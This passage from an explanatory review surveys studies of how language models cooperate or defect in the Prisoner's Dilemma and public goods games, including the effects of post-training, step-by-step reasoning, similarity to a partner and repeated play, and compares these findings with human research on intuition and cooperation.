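Part of the drop in cooperation after post-training comes from how the models react to each other over the 200 rounds. When Liu and colleagues increased the visible history from two rounds to forty, cooperation across the six games fell by 11 points in the most heavily trained versions, by 8 in those trained only on examples, and by 1 in base models. If a trained model answers defection with defection and its copy does the same, cooperation can collapse even if both began by cooperating. Averages over 200 rounds are therefore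 a poor guide to opening moves, where GPT-4 and people differed most clearly.

Post-training also does not always move cooperation in the same direction. Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages of training. A late stage that trained the model to follow instructions raised cooperation again, both in single decisions and in repeated play.

These results show that training a model to be an assistant doesn't automatically make it cooperate more, which is a serious problem for the simplest version of the helpfulness explanation. But the models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and their makers trained them with different data and methods, so the results don't show what post-training did to GPT-4 or Claude.

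Researchers could learn more by fine-tuning copies of one base model on different sets of dialogues, for example with and without examples of giving something up to help someone, and having every copy play the same game. Liu and colleagues compared versions that developers had already released, so they couldn't vary one factor at a time. The closest fine-tuning result comes from Kolluri and colleagues, whom Teo cites. They trained a model on people's responses in past social-science experiments, which brought its answers 36% closer to the human distribution than the base model's. Further training can therefore make a model's answers more like people's, but the 36% figure covers many kinds of questions and doesn't measure cooperation separately.

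### Nothing at stake

A chatbot loses nothing by being generous, since it can't spend the points. People might also cooperate more if the money were imaginary. The Japanese students whose game Polachek and colleagues reproduced cooperated more when the stakes were lower. If that trend extends down to zero, some of the gap between chatbots and people exists because the people were playing for real money.

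But the lack of stakes can't explain why chatbots differ so much from each other, or why GPT-4 usually cooperated in one study and hardly ever in another, since no chatbot had anything to lose. At most, it makes cooperation easier for a model that already tends to cooperate.

Researchers can't pay a chatbot, but they can test the effect of stakes by giving people the chatbot's exact prompt and no money. If these people cooperated more than people playing for money, at a rate closer to the chatbots', stakes would explain part of the gap.

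### Too little calculation, or too much recall?

A player has to work through the payoffs to see that defection is the right answer to a one-shot game. A chatbot that doesn't do this may give the answer that sounds best, which is usually "cooperate". GPT-3.5 fits this description, since its cooperation rate barely changed with the reward or the chance of another round, and its estimates of human behaviour in the two-step game made little sense. The models trained to reason before answering, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, nearly always defected, which is also consistent with this explanation.

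GPT-4 fits this explanation less well. In the two-step game, its opening moves matched its stated beliefs more closely than people's moves matched theirs, and it still cooperated. A model can calculate competently and also put a high value on its partner's payoff.

Liu and colleagues found another sign that small models react to the past more than they plan ahead. In the final round of a public goods game, keeping one's money always earns more, so the record of earlier rounds shouldn't affect a selfish player's choice. But showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points in models trained on examples and by 12 points in those trained further. The effect varied widely between model families, and some of it may be due to prompt length, since removing the record also shortened the prompt.

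Teo's bounded-rationality account starts from the opposite idea, that people are the ones who calculate too little. It treats a human decision as the textbook solution plus a correction for the shortcuts people take because they can't work everything out. On this view, a chatbot retrieves the textbook solution to any famous game from its training data, so its correction is close to zero. It should depart from the solution only in unfamiliar games, and in different ways from people. Reasoning models have limits too, but these come from computing budgets and the length of text they can process, not from human memory and attention.

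Teo proposes tests of the theory but reports no new data. For example, rewording a game should hardly change people's corrections, but it should change a chatbot's answers if the chatbot is only imitating human behaviour. In repeated games, a person's last move should influence their next one even after allowing for the state of the game, while a chatbot's should not. Teo also predicts that people depart further from textbook game theory when they face a particular opponent than when they see only the results of a large group.

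The Prisoner's Dilemma fits this theory poorly, since even in Teo's own survey of the evidence, people were closer to the textbook solution than GPT-3.5 was. The three larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested are even harder to reconcile with it. They cooperated in the famous game but mostly defected in newly generated games that they could not have read about, which is nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts.

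Recall could still matter if models retrieve how people write about cooperation rather than the game's solution. This would explain why renaming the moves lowered cooperation so much in those three models. It wouldn't explain why GPT-4 cooperated when the moves had neutral names, unless GPT-4 recognised the game from its payoffs.

The difference is hard to explain partly because researchers usually test explanations designed for people. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that relies less on such explanations. A language model writes short programs that predict a player's next move from the moves and payoffs so far. Software fits each program to part of the data, then scores how well it predicts the rest and how easy its code is to understand. The language model revises the better programs, and the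 process repeats. The researchers applied the method to rock-paper-scissors, but it could also be used on records of Prisoner's Dilemma games.

Researchers can apply the method separately to people and to a chatbot, then compare the two readable programs it produces line by line. Strategy frequency estimation, by contrast, can find only strategies that researchers have listed in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a program that predicts a player's moves well may still work differently from the player. Researchers would therefore have to test any explanation it suggested with new experiments.

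## Does step-by-step reasoning make chatbots defect?

Step-by-step reasoning often makes chatbots defect in a single-round game. Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, cooperated in all 100 trials of a Prisoner's Dilemma when it answered directly, and in none when it wrote out its reasoning first. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated nearly every time with or without reasoning. In a 20-round game, three newer reasoning models cooperated with a generous partner in 91% of rounds. Reasoning seems to make models follow the payoffs more closely. Whether that leads them to defect depends on the game and on whose payoffs they try to maximize.

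### Models trained to reason

The results for Qwen and Claude 3.7 come from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), which compared ordinary and reasoning models from five companies. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner, who receives double. This makes T = 300, R = 200, P = 100 and S = 0. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 separate trials.

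| Company | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95% | o1: 16% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3% | R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Same model, extended thinking: 96% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-30B: 100% | Same model, extended thinking: 0% |

The OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek rows each compare two different models. Li and Shirado assume that the two share most of their training, but they may differ in more than reasoning. The Claude and Qwen rows are better evidence because they compare a model with itself. With reasoning, cooperation fell by only 4 points for Claude but by 100 for Qwen. Li and Shirado count Claude's drop as statistically significant, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.12. DeepSeek-V3 already defected almost every time, so reasoning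 could hardly lower its cooperation further.

The prompt gave the models no goal. Li and Shirado also told them that future interaction was uncertain, which makes the game slightly different from a true one-shot game because a model could have cooperated in case it met its partner again.

Cooperation was always Option A and came first. If some models tend to pick the first option when they answer directly, reasoning may have lowered their cooperation partly by removing that bias. Li and Shirado recommend that future experiments vary the order.

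### Asking an ordinary model to reason

Researchers can also use the prompt to ask an ordinary model to reason step by step, which changes the form of the answer but not the model. Li and Shirado did this only with GPT-4o, and only in a public goods game. The game had four players and the same returns as the one Xie and colleagues used, but each player had to contribute all of their points or none.

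GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When it had to write five or six steps first, its contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. In a separate test, GPT-4o was shown its first answer and told to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. This lowered its contribution rate by 58%.

GPT-4o's contribution rate fell below 50% in both tests. Random answers would have given a rate of about 50%, so the reasoning seems to have pushed the model towards keeping its points. One five-step answer that Li and Shirado describe ended by considering how to maximise self-interest, a goal that was not in the prompt. An instruction to reconsider may also lower the rate by suggesting that the first answer was wrong, since a model that contributes 96% of the time has little room to contribute more.

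Models trained to reason also contributed less often than their ordinary counterparts in this group game. o1 contributed 20% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 2%. Qwen3-30B's rate fell from 64% without thinking to zero with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate again changed little, from 99% to 93%.

When groups of four repeated the game for ten rounds, groups of only GPT-4o kept contributing almost every time, while groups of only o1 contributed about 20% of the time. In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on, and o1 contributed somewhat more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that ordinary models contributed steadily in a repeated public goods game, while contributions from reasoning models declined or fluctuated. These results may not carry over to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because in a group, a player who stops contributing to punish one member also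 hurts the others.

### The dominance argument

One explanation is that written reasoning leads a model to the dominance argument, and the model then defects. In Li and Shirado's game, keeping the points earns 100 more whatever the partner does, but a model that answers at once may never compare the payoffs.

But this is a reason to defect only for a player who cares mainly about its own points. Giving costs the player 100 points and earns the partner 200, so for a player with own-payoff weight b, giving is better whenever

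100b < 200(1 − b), or b < 2/3.

A model that weighs both players' payoffs equally could do all the arithmetic correctly and still cooperate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may do this. For the other models, reasoning must have either introduced a preference for their own points or made an existing one matter more.

Li and Shirado offer a tentative explanation for that preference, though they did not test it. Developers train chatbots on human feedback, which probably rewards considerate answers, while some reasoning techniques come from programs for poker and other games in which one player's gain is another's loss.

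Changing the payoffs gives a better test of whether models follow the dominance argument. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a "harmony game", in which cooperating always earns the player more. Three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60% of the time. Three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated every time, as expected if they follow the dominance argument.

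The newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training, so reasoning may not be the only cause. De Melo and colleagues reduced how much the newer models could think, and these models still did better than the older ones. Some of the improvement probably came from training rather than from the extra thinking before each answer.

### When selfish reasoning favours cooperation

A selfish model may cooperate even in a one-shot game if it expects its partner to make the same choice. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested this with nine models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). In the plain one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the eight recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, defected essentially every time. GPT-4o, the only older model, cooperated fairly often and also defected fairly often.

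The researchers then gave each model a score for how similar it was to its partner. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. Their written reasoning still focused on their own payoff and rarely mentioned the joint total.

Models that used the similarity score in a calculation usually treated it as the chance that the partner would make the same move, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. By this reasoning, with Li and Shirado's payoffs and a similarity of x, cooperating would earn an expected 200x points and defecting would earn 100, so cooperating would be better when x is above 50%. This reasoning is controversial because a player's choice doesn't cause the partner's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker, and it defected even at 100% similarity.

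Kundu and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 3 Flash. It behaved similarly at all four settings, but at high effort it switched more abruptly from defection to cooperation as the similarity score rose. More reasoning brought its choices closer to the calculation without simply making it defect more. However, they collected only ten answers per decision, and a model given no information about similarity might respond differently to extra reasoning.

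### When the game is repeated

In a repeated game, a selfish player has a reason to cooperate if the partner rewards cooperation in later rounds. De Melo and colleagues had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners, with payoffs of T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2. Generous partners always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. Extortionist partners cooperated just often enough to encourage cooperation, but never so often that the model could outscore them.

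The newer reasoning models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionists. The paper suggests that these models responded more to their partner's strategy than the older ones did, but this is clearly true only of Gemini. By the paper's measure of effect size, Claude and GPT responded about as strongly in both generations.

The last round shows that models can play similarly for different reasons. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in round 20, when cooperation could no longer bring a reward. This fits a player that had cooperated to earn points in later rounds. GPT-5.2 may have had the same reason for cooperating with people in the separate experiment by Anwar and Georgalos. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round. Gemini 3 always did so if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the partner's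 facial expressions after each round.

Affonso found that a reasoning mode had almost no effect on cooperation in repeated games. The standard and thinking versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 both cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. These rates combine the Prisoner's Dilemma with other cooperation games. The standard versions also wrote some text before choosing, so the study compared less reasoning with more. That may be why the differences were so much smaller than in Li and Shirado's experiment.

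The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, told seven open models to reason step by step, aim for long-term rewards and expect a 99% chance of another round. Several cooperated consistently in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cooperated 92% of the time when its prompt listed the last two rounds and 21% when the prompt listed the last 80. Across the four games in the experiment, models that chose without written reasoning generally coped better with long histories.

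The researchers then trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about a public goods game that looked ahead to later rounds. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. It reached nearly 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the training examples did not cover. This is evidence that changing how a model reasons can change whether it cooperates. But 98% of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned both to look ahead and to cooperate.

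### Inside a reasoning trace

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines, sentence by sentence, the text that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, writes before it answers. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed opponents: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that moved at random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, listed up to ten past rounds and told the model to serve its own long-run interest.

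The researchers paused the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions: which kind of opponent the model faced, and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. Comparing the probabilities before the first sentence and after the last shows how reasoning changed the model's choice.

| Opponent | Better move for the model | Probability of defecting before reasoning | After reasoning |
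|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | Defect | 34% | 94% |
| Moves at random | Defect | 32% | 87% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 29% | 65% |

Reasoning pushed the model towards defection against all four opponents, including tit-for-tat, where defecting cost it points. With a 70% chance of another round, steady cooperation with tit-for-tat earns an expected 10 points, and always defecting earns 7.3. Even after both players have defected, a model that cooperates from then on expects 7 points, compared with 3.3 if it keeps defecting. (The table leaves out grim trigger because the best move against it depends on whether the model has already defected.)

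The model often went wrong because it misidentified its opponent. As mutual defections piled up, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects. In 95% of the rounds where its final answer misidentified tit-for-tat, it had favoured the right answer earlier in the trace. When it identified tit-for-tat correctly, it was much more likely to cooperate.

The chatbot's answer about the opponent usually settled before its choice of move. Against tit-for-tat, the answer about the opponent settled 88% of the way through a typical reasoning trace, while the choice of move typically settled only near the end. Changes in the answer about the opponent also predicted later changes in the choice of move better than the reverse.

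This order doesn't prove that the belief caused the move, because something earlier in the trace could have influenced both. When the researchers removed single sentences, the model's predictions for later ones changed, so the text does affect the reasoning that follows. But they did not test whether changing the model's belief about its opponent changed its move. They also found signs of concepts inside the model that the text mentioned only later or not at all. In one trace, words related to exploitation showed up in the model's internal activity 605 tokens (short pieces of text) before "exploit" appeared in the text.

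Comparing a model's answers before and after reasoning has another weakness. A model trained to reason rarely has to answer without reasoning first, so its initial answers may not resemble those of an ordinary chatbot.

### Do people cooperate more when they decide quickly?

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 paper by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who reported that people cooperate more when they decide quickly. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* describes the theory behind this finding, the social heuristics hypothesis. According to this theory, people get into the habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, and they act selfishly only after they have had time to reflect.

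The evidence for the theory is disputed. Researchers often test it by making some people decide within a time limit and others wait, but many people miss the limit. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) points out that in the main studies, time pressure increased cooperation only when researchers excluded the people who had missed it. If hesitant people are also less cooperative, excluding them could make the hurried group look more cooperative even if hurrying changed nobody's choice. The paper's own tests, designed to avoid such problems, still supported the theory.

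The effect of time pressure also depends on how researchers apply it and how they describe the game. In earlier experiments, a ten-second limit started only after people had left the instruction screen, which had no time limit. When Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, put the limit on the instruction screen, people cooperated less in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that time pressure increased cooperation in a public goods game described as a competition, but not in the same game with its usual cooperative description.

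In repeated games, people's quick choices seem to depend on their partners. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* reports that people cooperated more at the start of each repeated game and then adapted to their partners' behavior. When partners mostly defect, people's quick choices gradually shift to defection too.

Giving people a time limit is only roughly comparable to turning off a chatbot's reasoning mode, because a hurried person may still think the game through, while a chatbot that answers directly writes no intermediate steps. The idea that players cooperate on impulse and defect after deliberation fits Qwen3-30B in a one-shot game better than it fits people, since researchers still disagree about whether the effect exists in people.
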